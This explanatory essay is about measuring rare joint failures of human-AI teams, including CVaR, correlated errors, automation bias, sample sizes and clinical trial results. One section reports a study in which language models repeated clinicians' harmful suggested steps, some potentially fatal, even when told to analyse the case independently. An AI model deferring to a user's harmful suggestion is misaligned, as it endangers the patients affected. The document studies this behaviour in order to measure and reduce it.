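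These changes are usually impossible to observe because each person receives only one treatment, as *Safe Individualized Treatment Rules with Controllable Harm Rates* (2025) explains. In the example, the results are compatible with anywhere from 0 to 80 harmed patients. If misses with and without AI were unrelated, 72 patients would be harmed. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) shows that a treatment that helps a subgroup on average must sometimes harm many of its members if outcomes with and without it are only weakly correlated. Experiments in which the same radiologist reads each X-ray twice can narrow the range, though some changes between readings will be due to chance.

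Comparing groups is more practical. In a case study in *Treatment Effect Risk* (2022), the estimated average effect of a change was positive, though the true effect could have been zero. But the average effect was negative for a subgroup making up about 56% of the population, defined by recorded characteristics. When the analysis used only four characteristics, including age and living in the Paris region, it found no significant risk. Unequal harm is therefore a good reason to look at the worst-affected people or groups, but not to prefer pooled CVaR to the mean.

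The remaining reply is that the case mix may change. CVaR gives an upper limit on the mean loss after such a change, but the limit covers only hazards that appear in the data. Löhr and colleagues show the danger in a simulated driving task where a short route is faster on average but leads to a crash in about 27% of drives. A program that minimized CVaR using its estimated crash probabilities took this route as long as its data contained no crashes, because its estimates then included no crash losses. A program that also considered other crash probabilities compatible with its few observations never crashed.

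If a hospital knows how its case mix might change, it can calculate the mean loss for each possible mix. CVaR is more useful when the hospital doesn't know which cases will become more common, although it may then be very pessimistic.

The expected-utility argument seems right for choosing between teams when people accept the losses and know the case mix. In practice they rarely do, so a large difference in CVaR is a good reason to re-examine the weights and look for badly affected groups. That difference alone isn't enough to reject the team with the lower mean loss.

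### The costs of optimizing CVaR

Developers can also train an AI system to minimize CVaR, but this may make the probabilities it reports less *calibrated*. In a calibrated system, for example, diagnoses given an 80% probability are correct 80% of the time. Löhr and colleagues describe a case in which the true probabilities of two outcomes are 80% and 20%. Under a common scoring rule, a model that minimizes the average loss reports exactly those probabilities, while one that minimizes the loss above a cutoff of 0.5 reports 61% and 39%.

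The scoring rule gives a loss of −log(probability) for the outcome that occurs, and only losses above the cutoff count. Lowering the likely outcome's probability from 80% to 61% raises its loss to 0.5, which isn't above the cutoff. It also raises the unlikely outcome's probability from 20% to 39%, which reduces a loss that does count from 1.61 to 0.93. The model's predictions therefore look less certain than they should. A clinician who sees 61% may order a test that 80% would have made unnecessary, and can't tell that the probability has already been lowered out of caution.

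Verma and colleagues derive a more general trade-off, in which minimizing CVaR improves calibration for high-loss cases but worsens it for ordinary ones. In their simulation of a rare disease, however, the average calibration error fell from 6.44% to 3.67%. They give no separate figure for ordinary cases, so the simulation doesn't show how much calibration worsened for them. Among sick patients, the error fell from 21.08% to 7.53%, but this is hard to interpret because even a perfectly calibrated model looks badly calibrated in a group where everyone has the disease. None of this affects a study that only uses CVaR to evaluate a team, because calculating a score doesn't change the AI's probabilities.

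Choices based on CVaR can also be unstable. Mulumudi and colleagues prove that when losses are so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite, changing one observation can reverse which of two options has the lower CVaR, even when one option is clearly better in the long run. The probability of such a reversal falls slowly as the study grows. For some loss distributions, a study 100 times as large reduces it only about tenfold, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

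The paper says the mean doesn't share this weakness, but its example doesn't support that. Fewer than a share α of cases in the example have any loss, so CVaR is the mean divided by α, and the observation that reverses a choice based on CVaR would also reverse one based on the mean. Severity scores capped at 100 also can't have infinite variance, although uncapped losses, such as the cost of compensation claims, might come close.

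Even with capped scores, one case can determine the result of a comparison. Without its one serious miss, Team B would have half Team A's mean loss and the same CVaR at 1%. That miss makes the means equal and raises Team B's CVaR to almost 11 times Team A's. With so few serious misses, neither measure ranks the teams reliably.

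## How often do the human and the AI fail together?

Few studies count joint failures, the cases that both the AI and the person get wrong. Multiplying their separate error rates gives the joint failure rate only if their errors are independent. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, multiplies the rates for laboratory hazards. If a person notices 80% of hazards and an AI notices 70%, they miss 20% and 30%. The joint failure rate is then 6%, so together they would catch 94%.

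Radpour uses the calculation to argue that an AI with modest accuracy can still make a competent person safer. That is a fair point, but the 6% is correct only if the errors are independent, meaning that the AI is equally likely to miss a hazard whether or not the person misses it. Otherwise, the same two accuracy figures allow any joint failure rate from 0% to 20%. Suppose the person misses 200 of 1,000 hazards and the AI misses 300. If the AI catches all 200 that the person missed, the joint failure rate is 0%. If its 300 misses include all 200, the rate is 20%, and the AI catches nothing the person missed.

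To calculate the rate, we also need the correlation between the errors, r. If the person is wrong in a share h of cases and the AI in a share m, the formula, which Guo and colleagues also use, is

joint failure = h × m + r × √(h(1 − h) × m(1 − m))

| Correlation between errors | Joint failure |
|---|---|
| −0.33 (lowest possible) | 0% |
| 0 (independent) | 6% |
| 0.2 | 9.7% |
| 0.4 | 13.3% |
| 0.76 (highest possible) | 20% |

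Correlation matters even more when errors are rare. If the person and the AI each fail in 1% of cases, and their failures are independent, both will fail in one case in 10,000 on average. A correlation of only 0.1 raises that to about 11 cases in 10,000.

Even the 20% limit depends on the person working as carefully as before and acting on every correct warning. A person who relaxes because the AI has raised no alarm may miss hazards they would have caught alone. Radpour acknowledges that errors become most dangerous when people defer to the AI, but expects that if the AI only advises, its errors will be largely unrelated to human lapses. This expectation needs to be tested by measurement.

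### How a tool's failures affect its user

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, built a model that doesn't assume the human and the machine fail independently. It describes a reader using computer prompts, the same kind of team as in the mammography reanalysis that Povyakalo and Alberdi later worked on. The model covers only women who have cancer, so every failure is a miss.

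For one kind of cancer, let M be the share that the tool misses. The reader misses a share H₀ of the cancers that the tool marks correctly and a share H₁ of those it misses. The team's failure rate is then

(1 − M) × H₀ + M × H₁ = H₀ + M × t, where t = H₁ − H₀

So t is the extra human failure that goes with a tool failure. Across different kinds of cancer, the overall rate is

team failure = average H₀ + average M × average t + covariance of M and t

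The *covariance* is positive if the tool tends to miss the cancers for which t is high. The researchers illustrate this with made-up but realistic figures:

| | Easy cancers | Difficult cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers in the trial | 80% | 20% |
| Share of cancers in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Tool misses (M) | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses if the tool is right (H₀) | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses if the tool is wrong (H₁) | 18% | 90% |

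The team's failure rate is 0.14 + 0.07 × 0.04 = 0.143 on easy cancers and 0.40 + 0.41 × 0.50 = 0.605 on difficult ones. Weighting these by the case mix gives 0.235 in the trial and 0.189 in the field. For the field, the three terms of the overall formula are 0.166, 0.009 (the product of the averages) and 0.014 (the covariance). The covariance is larger than the product of the averages, and leaving it out would give a failure rate of 0.175, which is too low.

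Suppose the developers can make the tool miss a tenth as many easy cancers or a tenth as many difficult ones:

| Team failure rate | Trial | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 0.235 | 0.189 |
| Better on easy cancers | 0.233 | 0.187 |
| Better on difficult cancers | 0.198 | 0.171 |
| Tool never misses | 0.192 | 0.166 |

For every 1,000 cancers in the field, the improvement on easy cancers prevents 57 AI misses but only about two team failures, because readers usually find those cancers anyway. The improvement on difficult cancers prevents 37 AI misses and 18 team failures. A developer who tested the AI alone would choose the improvement on easy cancers, even though it prevents fewer team failures.

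The last row shows the lowest failure rate that improving the tool can achieve. Even if the tool marked every cancer, readers would still dismiss 14% of the easy ones and 40% of the difficult ones. Lowering the rate further requires changing how readers respond to correct marks, for example through training.

These predictions assume that readers respond to the tool's successes and failures as before, but readers might become less attentive as the tool improves. Strigini and colleagues think this would happen slowly in screening, because cancers are rare and readers seldom see the tool miss one.

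The same figures show why it is hard to tell what causes joint failures. For every 1,000 cancers in the field, the tool misses 104, and the reader also misses 48 of those. Multiplying the overall failure rates predicts 20 joint failures. Doing the calculation separately for easy and difficult cancers, then adding the results, predicts 34, because both partners do worse on the difficult ones. The other 14 arise because readers do worse when the tool is wrong, even on cancers of the same class. The tool may have misled them, or each class may contain harder cancers that both tend to miss. Strigini and colleagues warn that a high t can have either cause.

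### Cases that are difficult for both

Two partners can fail together without communicating. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) shows this mathematically for methods of finding software faults. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and each of two checkers independently misses 80% of the hard cases and 10% of the rest. Each misses 17% overall, so if their failures were independent across all cases, both would miss 2.9% of them. But both miss 64% of the hard cases and 1% of the others, which is 7.3% of all cases. If a different tenth of cases were hard for the second checker, both would miss only 2.4%, so partners with different weaknesses can do better than independence predicts.

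Knight and Leveson found the harmful kind of dependence in a 1986 software experiment. They ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests, and the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

People and AI seem to share some difficulties but not all. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite evidence that breast lesions that are hard for radiologists to diagnose are also hard for AI. However, *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* looked at 26 cancers that only one of the two had detected, and found that the cancers the AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those people missed. This comparison leaves out cancers that both missed, so it can't show how often they fail together.

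### Higher accuracy, similar blind spots

An AI's accuracy can improve a lot without making joint failures much rarer. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026) tested this in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. Each player followed one of two hidden conventions for interpreting hints. Language models read a record of the opening rounds and inferred which convention each player used. The researchers counted how often three copies of the same model were all wrong about a player who had received a hint.

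| | GPT-5.4-mini | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One copy wrong | 32% | 11% |
| All three wrong, if independent | 3.4% | 0.15% |
| All three wrong, observed | 16% | 9% |
| Equivalent number of independent observers | 1.64 | 1.11 |

The last row is the logarithm of the observed joint failure rate divided by the logarithm of the single error rate. It would be 3 if the copies failed independently and 1 if they always failed together. By this measure, the second and third copies of Opus 5.5 added almost nothing.

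Opus 5.5 was more accurate than GPT-5.4-mini mostly because it made fewer of the errors on which a model's copies disagree. When one GPT-5.4-mini answer about a player was wrong, three others were also wrong 41% of the time. For Opus, the figure was 78%. Shared difficulty explained most of the excess joint failures, but Opus copies still failed together 1.66 times as often as difficulty and accuracy alone would predict. Letting Opus reason for longer didn't help. A mixed team of four Claude models was less accurate on average than the Opus team but failed together less often (7.5% compared with 9.0%).

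Beaumaster and Schrater found similar patterns in three sets of human judgments, most of them made independently. When labeling small photographs, three people were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. The ratio was 2.7 both for judging emotions in video clips and for forecasting world events. Among the most accurate tenth of forecasters, three were all wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with an expected 0.15%.

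The forecasting data also help to separate shared errors caused by influence from those caused by hard questions. Forecasters with the same training shared no more errors than those with different training, after allowing for question difficulty and each person's accuracy. But pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. This suggests that seeing other people's answers spreads errors, although similar people may also have ended up on the same teams.

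Shared errors increase harm when harm requires both readers to be wrong, and reduce it when one error is enough. Suppose two readers are each wrong on 20% of cases. Both are wrong on 4% of cases if their errors are independent, and on 20% if their errors are fully shared. At least one is wrong on 36% of cases if their errors are independent, and on 20% if they are fully shared. A clinic that recalls a patient whenever either reader raises an alarm would therefore miss more cancers but have fewer false alarms if its readers shared their errors.

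None of these results comes from human-AI pairs. Copies of one model have the same training, so they might share more errors than a model and a person do.

### Measurements of people and AI on the same cases

*Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) supports that expectation. It tested people and four AI models on detecting synthetic legal evidence, using 999 images. Correctness correlated at 0.66 to 0.84 between pairs of models, but only at 0.26 to 0.34 between people and a model.

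Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. They compared the most common answer from three people with the answer from Anthropic's Sonnet model. The correlation between the human and Sonnet errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and those of Google's Gemini. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) also compared people with an AI in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, where 46 physicians gave 736 answers to dermatology questions before seeing the AI's answers. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared fine-tuned language models with the majority vote of experts on 89 management research pitches.

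| Task | Human wrong | AI wrong | Both wrong, if independent | Both wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety judgments | 37.5% | 34.7% | 13.0% | 22.0% |
| Dermatology questions | 29.2% | 12.5% | 3.7% | 6.0% |
| Research pitches | 58.4% | 37.1% | 21.7% | 22.5% |

Joint failures were 1.6 to 1.7 times as common as independence predicts in the first two studies, and about as common as predicted in the third. Assuming independence therefore sometimes gives the right rate, but only counting the joint failures could show that. These failures were also unlike rare disasters, because Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that both people and AI found hard, and the experts were usually wrong about the research pitches. The Hanabi and photograph results suggest that assuming independence could be much less accurate when errors are rare.

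Amoei and colleagues want each hospital to measure how often its clinicians and a language model fail together on its own patients before adopting the model. The clinician and the model would judge every case separately, and the hospital would count how often both were right, only one was right, and neither was right. The researchers know of no published counts like these for a hospital's own cases.

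Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a system if, for example, joint failures exceed 1.2 times the rate that independence predicts. A weakness of this rule is that joint failures can be less common in a system with a higher ratio. In the Hanabi results, Opus 5.5 had about 60 times as many joint failures as independence predicts and GPT-5.4-mini had fewer than five times as many, yet joint failures were less common with Opus. A high ratio is a reason to distrust a calculation that assumes independence, but the actual rate of joint failures is a better guide to harm. Amoei and colleagues also propose a separate, stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm.

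### When the person follows the AI

Joint failures can also come from *automation bias*, which *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) defines as accepting AI recommendations uncritically and so making errors when the AI is wrong.

The dermatology study allows a direct count of shared failures because the physicians answered each question, saw the AI's answer with its sources, and could then change their own.

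| Physicians' wrong answers | Before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (644 decisions) | 171 | 67 |
| AI wrong (92 decisions) | 44 | 61 |
| Total | 215 | 128 |

After physicians saw the AI's advice, their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but joint failures also rose, from 44 to 61. Joint failures made up about a fifth of the physicians' errors before the advice and almost half afterward. Shared difficulty can't explain the increase, since the same physicians answered the same questions both times. Some physicians might have changed their answers on reconsideration without any advice, and the study had no control group to check this.

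The sources seemed to affect whether physicians kept a correct answer. Physicians who were initially right gave up their answer in 15 of the 23 decisions where they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only two of the 25 where they thought none did. The numbers are small and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so the difference doesn't prove that the sources caused the errors.

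Shi and colleagues found a similar pattern with two kinds of AI help. One showed people up to three possible answers without marking the AI's top answer. On items that Sonnet alone got wrong, human accuracy was 36.7% without this help and 20.6% with it. When the right answer was among the options but wasn't the AI's top answer, people rarely chose it.

The other kind of help divided the task into smaller questions, most of which Gemini had already answered. With this help, overall human accuracy was slightly higher (64.5% compared with 62.5%). But on items that Gemini got wrong on its own, human accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, which implies that joint failures rose from about 23% to 29% of all items. The researchers didn't design these comparisons to establish cause and effect, so differences between the groups may explain part of the change.

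Published rates of automation bias vary widely, partly because researchers divide by different totals. In the dermatology study, physicians abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one 17 times. That is 2.3% of all 736 decisions, but 35% of the 48 in which it could have happened. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that wrong advice overturned correct judgments in 38 of 560 pathology assessments, or about 7%. In the lung pathology study, someone adopted an error from the AI in 12 observations, or 0.2%. The totals behind the 7% and 0.2% rates include cases in which the AI was right, so both rates would be low for any AI that is rarely wrong, however readily people followed its mistakes.

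Some people resist bad advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which AI explanations improved laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even with wrong advice. By contrast, the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan found a clear drop. It may have understated the effect of reading bad advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

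People may defer less to an AI than to a colleague. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, showed radiologists the marks that a first reader, either a person or an AI, had left on mammograms. When the first reader had missed a cancer, the second also missed it in 32 of 52 readings. When the first had found it, the second missed it in 13 of 316. This gap probably arose both because some cancers were hard for either reader to see and because the first reader's marks influenced the second. But when the first opinion was equally wrong, the odds that the second reader would correct it were about twice as high if it came from the AI as if it came from a person. Most of this difference came from correcting false alarms, so it is weaker evidence that readers would notice a cancer the AI had missed.

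### When the AI follows the person

Clinicians can also influence a language model, because they often tell it what they think before asking for its opinion. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis of 58 cases from a randomized trial. The model reproduced all of the clinician's suggested diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* measured how often models repeat suggestions that could hurt a patient. The researchers gave 61 published medical cases to 21 versions of eight models, along with notes from a simulated clinician who hadn't thought of the correct diagnosis. The notes recommended some harmful next steps, which experts graded by severity. The researchers told the models to do their own analysis and had each version answer every case 20 times.

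| Possible harm | Steps repeated at least once in 20 answers | Steps repeated in more than half of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% |

These figures are averages across the models. The models repeated the most dangerous suggested steps less often, but still repeated almost a third of the potentially fatal ones at least once. The risk in a single consultation is lower than the percentages in the middle column, because a step counted as repeated even if it appeared in only one of 20 answers. The percentages for individual models imply that only 27 steps were graded potentially fatal. GPT-4o, an older model, repeated 77.8% of these at least once, while Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning repeated 11.1%.

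The right-hand column also shows what would remain if a hospital ran the model 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half the answers. This filter would remove most of the harmful repetition, but it also removed 20.5% of the helpful steps that an expert clinician had suggested. That loss could be serious, since most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions.

Another approach is to tell the model that the clinician is inexperienced or unsure. In three models, this reduced the share of mildly harmful steps that were repeated in more than half of answers from 23.2% to 2.8%. For fatal steps, the share fell only from 3.7% to 2.9%.

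The simulation shows how a clinician's error can become a joint failure, but not whether real clinicians would then act on the error. They might well feel more confident in their judgment, because the model would seem to have reached the same conclusion independently.

Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their judgment before seeing the AI's, and that the model answer without seeing the clinician's, so that neither can influence the other. This procedure is much like the hybrid confirmation tree. Recording an answer first isn't enough if the person can then change it. The physicians in the dermatology study recorded their answers first and still abandoned 17 correct ones for the AI's wrong ones. Keeping the original answers would have prevented those 17 joint failures, but not the 44 in which the physician and the AI were both wrong from the start.

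## How many cases does it take to estimate a rare failure?

Counting joint failures is the surest way to learn how often they happen, but a typical study is too small to contain any if they are rare. Suppose again that a person and an AI each fail on 1% of cases. A study of 1,000 cases has a 90% chance of containing no joint failures if their errors are independent, and about a one-in-three chance if the errors have a correlation of 0.1. A result of zero is therefore weak evidence that the errors are independent.

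### When a study finds no failures

If failures happen at a rate p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, this falls to 5% when n × p is about 3. After n cases without a failure, researchers can therefore rule out rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure.

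Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, explain what this kind of confidence means. If the true failure rate were above the limit, a test of this length would have at most a 5% chance of showing no failures. That isn't the same as a 95% probability that the rate is below the limit, which also depends on what people knew before the test.

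30,000 cases may not be enough, because even a good team will probably fail at least once. A team with a true failure rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without a failure. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 cases if one failure occurs and about 63,000 if two do.

### Measuring and comparing failure rates

To estimate a failure rate, researchers have to observe some failures. The *standard error* is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a count of rare events, it is about the square root of the count, so if the expected count is 25 failures, the observed count will typically differ by about five, or 20%. If failures happen once in 1,000 cases, observing 25 of them takes about 25,000 cases. Reducing the error to 10% takes 100 failures, or 100,000 cases.

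Comparing two conditions takes more cases, because chance affects both rates. *Power* is the probability that a study will detect a real difference of a given size. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of cases in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 comes from the significance level, and 0.84 comes from the power. If the rate falls from 0.10% to 0.05%, n is about 47,000.

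| Goal | Independent cases needed | Failures expected |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% | 900 per condition | 180 and 135 |
| Rule out a rate above 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | none may occur |
| Rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | none may occur |
| Estimate a rate of 1 in 1,000 with a 20% standard error | 25,000 | 25 |
| Detect a fall from 0.10% to 0.05% | 47,000 per condition | 47 and 24 |

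A study large enough to show a five-point gain in accuracy would need about 50 times as many cases to show that serious failures have halved. In the invented example of 10,000 X-rays, the human alone made five serious misses and the team made ten. If those were the true rates, a study with 10,000 X-rays in each condition would detect the difference only about one time in four.

### The sampling error of CVaR

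CVaR has the same difficulty, because it depends on the few cases in the tail. In a large sample, its variance (the square of its standard error) is approximately

variance of the CVaR estimate = [tail variance + (1 − α)(CVaR − VaR)²] / (nα)

The tail variance measures how much losses differ among the worst share α of cases. The other term in the brackets reflects random variation in how many cases fall beyond the cutoff. Both terms follow from writing CVaR as VaR plus the average excess over VaR, divided by α. For one case, the variance of that excess is α times the quantity in brackets. This variance is divided by n because the excess is averaged over n cases, and by α² because the average is divided by α.

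For Team B at a tail fraction of 1%, one-tenth of the cases in the tail have a loss of 100 and the rest have a loss of 1. The tail variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 99², or about 882, and CVaR − VaR is 9.9. With 10,000 cases, the variance of the CVaR estimate is (882 + 0.99 × 98) / 100 = 9.8. The standard error is therefore about 3.1, on a CVaR of 10.9.

*Performance-based regularization in mean-CVaR portfolio optimization* (2011) proves that CVaR estimates follow a bell curve in large samples, so a rough 95% interval for Team B's CVaR runs from 4.8 to 17.0. The same 10,000 cases would give Team B's accuracy to within about 0.3 percentage points, and its mean loss of 0.20 with a standard error of 0.03.

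With 1,000 cases, there is a 37% chance that Team B makes no serious misses. Its estimated CVaR would then be 1.0, the same as Team A's. Comparing CVaRs also takes as many cases as comparing counts of serious misses. Distinguishing a CVaR of 10.9 from one of 20.8 takes about 23,500 cases in each condition, the same number as distinguishing a rate of one serious miss per 1,000 cases from a rate of two per 1,000.

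A common shortcut treats the cutoff as known, which leaves only the tail variance in the formula. *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions* (2010) warns that this understates the standard error, because researchers estimate the cutoff from the same data. The shortcut makes little difference for Team B, but if losses beyond the cutoff become exponentially rarer as they get larger, it makes the standard error about 30% too small.

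Losses with no upper limit can be even harder to estimate. Mulumudi and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error that is proportional to 1/α and, when the variance is infinite, shrinks more slowly than usual as cases are added. Halving the error normally takes four times as many cases, but in one heavy-tailed situation they cover, it takes eight times as many. Severity scores capped at 100 avoid this problem, but severe cases are still scarce.

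### Why more participants can't replace more cases

These calculations assume that every response is independent, but in most experiments with human-AI teams, each person judges several cases and several people judge each case. If an X-ray is confusing, many readers will get it wrong, so the tenth reading of it adds less information than a reading of a new X-ray.

Suppose that each case gets m responses, and that two responses to the same case have a correlation of ρ, called the *intraclass correlation*. The variance of the average is then larger than for independent responses by a factor called the *design effect*:

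design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the number of independent responses that would be equally informative. *First, do NOHARM* reports intraclass correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 for AI answers to different versions of the same base case. At those values, its 1,100 tasks provide about as much information as 115 to 185 independent ones. The researchers account for this correlation by resampling whole base cases when they calculate confidence intervals.

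The table applies a correlation of 0.5 to two experiments with people. The value is only illustrative, since the correlation for people could be quite different, especially for their rare errors.

| Experiment | Responses | Cases | Design effect | Equivalent independent responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care experiment, 462 participants | 4,620 | 10 | 231.5 | 20 |
| The same with 924 participants | 9,240 | 10 | 462.5 | 20 |
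| NOHARM, 101 physicians | 606 | 100 | 3.5 | 172 |

Doubling the number of participants in the intensive-care experiment would add almost no information. However many people take part, the equivalent number of independent responses can't exceed the number of cases divided by ρ, which gives a limit of 20 here. NOHARM collected far fewer responses but spread them over ten times as many cases. Even if ρ were only 0.05, NOHARM's 606 responses would be equivalent to about 480 independent ones, and the intensive-care experiment's 4,620 to about 190.

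The table ignores the similarity between one person's responses to different cases. When P people judge C cases and give N responses in all, a fuller formula is

variance of the average = V(people)/P + V(cases)/C + V(rest)/N

Each V is the variance from one source. Recruiting more people shrinks the first and last terms, but only adding cases shrinks the middle term. NOHARM's main analysis uses this kind of model, with separate effects for the physician and the case.

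Using the same cases with and without AI helps, because a case that is hard in both conditions no longer distorts the comparison. But the benefit of AI also varies from case to case, as it did in the intensive-care experiment, and its ten patients are too few to show how common each result is. Even if the AI had not badly misled people about any of the ten, patients about whom it would do so could still have made up as much as 26% of the population.

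NOHARM also has too few responses to reveal rare harm. The study assigned 202 responses to each of three conditions: conventional resources, a chat interface to GPT-5.4, and any resource the physician chose. If a condition produced no severe errors in 202 independent responses, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. If the rate without AI were 10%, AI would have to cut it to about 3% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

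Adding more cases can't make up for having too few people either. If one clinician in 20 would use an AI tool dangerously, a study of 50 clinicians has an 8% chance of including none of them, even if each clinician sees thousands of patients.

### Two trials that counted patient outcomes

Trials in ordinary care can include many more cases, because patients arrive anyway and each one is a new case. Two recent trials counted outcomes that matter directly to patients. One is MASAI, the Swedish mammography trial by Gommers and colleagues. The other, described in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), took place at 16 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya and found no significant reduction in treatment failures.

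| | MASAI | Penda | Penda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Interval cancer | Treatment failure within 14 days | Hospitalization or death |
| People with AI | 53,043 | 4,693 | 4,693 |
| People without AI | 52,872 | 4,654 | 4,654 |
| Events with AI | 82 | 102 | 14 |
| Events without AI | 93 | 94 | 17 |
| Ratio, AI to no AI | 0.88 | 0.77 (adjusted) | 0.77 (adjusted) |
| 95% interval | 0.65 to 1.18 | 0.55 to 1.08 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

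The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the MASAI group sizes, and multiplying them by the published rates gives the event counts. MASAI's ratio is a rate ratio and Penda's are odds ratios, but the two measures are almost the same for outcomes this rare.

MASAI's main aim was to show *non-inferiority*, meaning that screening with AI isn't worse by more than a margin the researchers set in advance, in this case 20% more interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was 18% more, so the trial succeeded, but only because the AI group happened to have fewer interval cancers. If both groups had had 93 interval cancers, the confidence interval would have extended to about 33% more, and the trial would have failed to show non-inferiority.

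MASAI also doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Its results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. If the observed rates were the true ones, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as the trial had. The evidence is even weaker for the most worrying cancers. The AI group had 38 interval cancers of stage T2 or above (mostly tumors larger than 2 cm) and the other group had 48, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

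Sensitivity rose significantly, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, calculated from the published figures by counting interval cancers as the misses. Most of the rise came from these extra detections, since sensitivity with AI would still have been 78.4% if that group had had 93 interval cancers, the same number as the group without AI. An average can therefore improve clearly while the evidence about missed cancers remains uncertain.

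The Penda trial was smaller, and Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect only a large effect, a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. The power formula gives about 2,300 patients per group for this. But they randomly assigned clinicians, not patients, to the AI tool, so they allowed for a design effect of 1.5. With about 90 patients per clinician, an intraclass correlation of less than 0.01 is enough to produce a design effect this large. They also allowed for losing track of some patients, and aimed for 9,000 in total.

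The raw failure rate was higher with AI, at 2.2% compared with 2.0%, but the adjusted odds of failure were 23% lower. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinicians and between clinics. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, one of which supplied 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the other. The adjustment is reasonable, but the result is weak evidence of benefit because its direction depends on the adjustment. The estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with AI to one more.

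Hospitalizations and deaths were too rare to compare, with an interval running from a 70% reduction to almost a doubling. The trial's summary describes the AI as safe, and reviewers judged that it had caused none of the serious events. But Agweyu and colleagues caution that the lack of a difference doesn't establish equal safety, since the trial had no non-inferiority margin and too few patients to detect rare harms. Two outside academics calculated that detecting modest differences in such events would take more than 100,000 patients, and the organizers decided not to extend the trial. The power formula gives a similar figure, about 60,000 patients per group to detect a one-quarter reduction from the observed rate, even without clustering.

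Common errors are much easier to study. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), Korom and colleagues found that clinicians at Penda made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with an earlier version of the tool. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, according to OpenAI, Penda's partner in the research. This is good evidence about everyday mistakes, but whether the tool also prevents deaths depends on how often those mistakes are fatal, which neither Penda study could measure.

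### The limits of reliability testing

Engineers faced this problem with safety-critical software long before it arose with AI. In the early 1990s, two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing can't establish the reliability such software needs. In one of their examples, a system must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this requirement would run for an average of about 10 billion hours before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

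They also considered whether engineers could extrapolate from how the failure rate falls as they fix bugs. In one experimental program, the failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, similarly argued that requirements for critical software are often near or beyond what engineers can achieve or demonstrate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recall that requirements of less than one failure in a billion hours prompted the 1993 paper.

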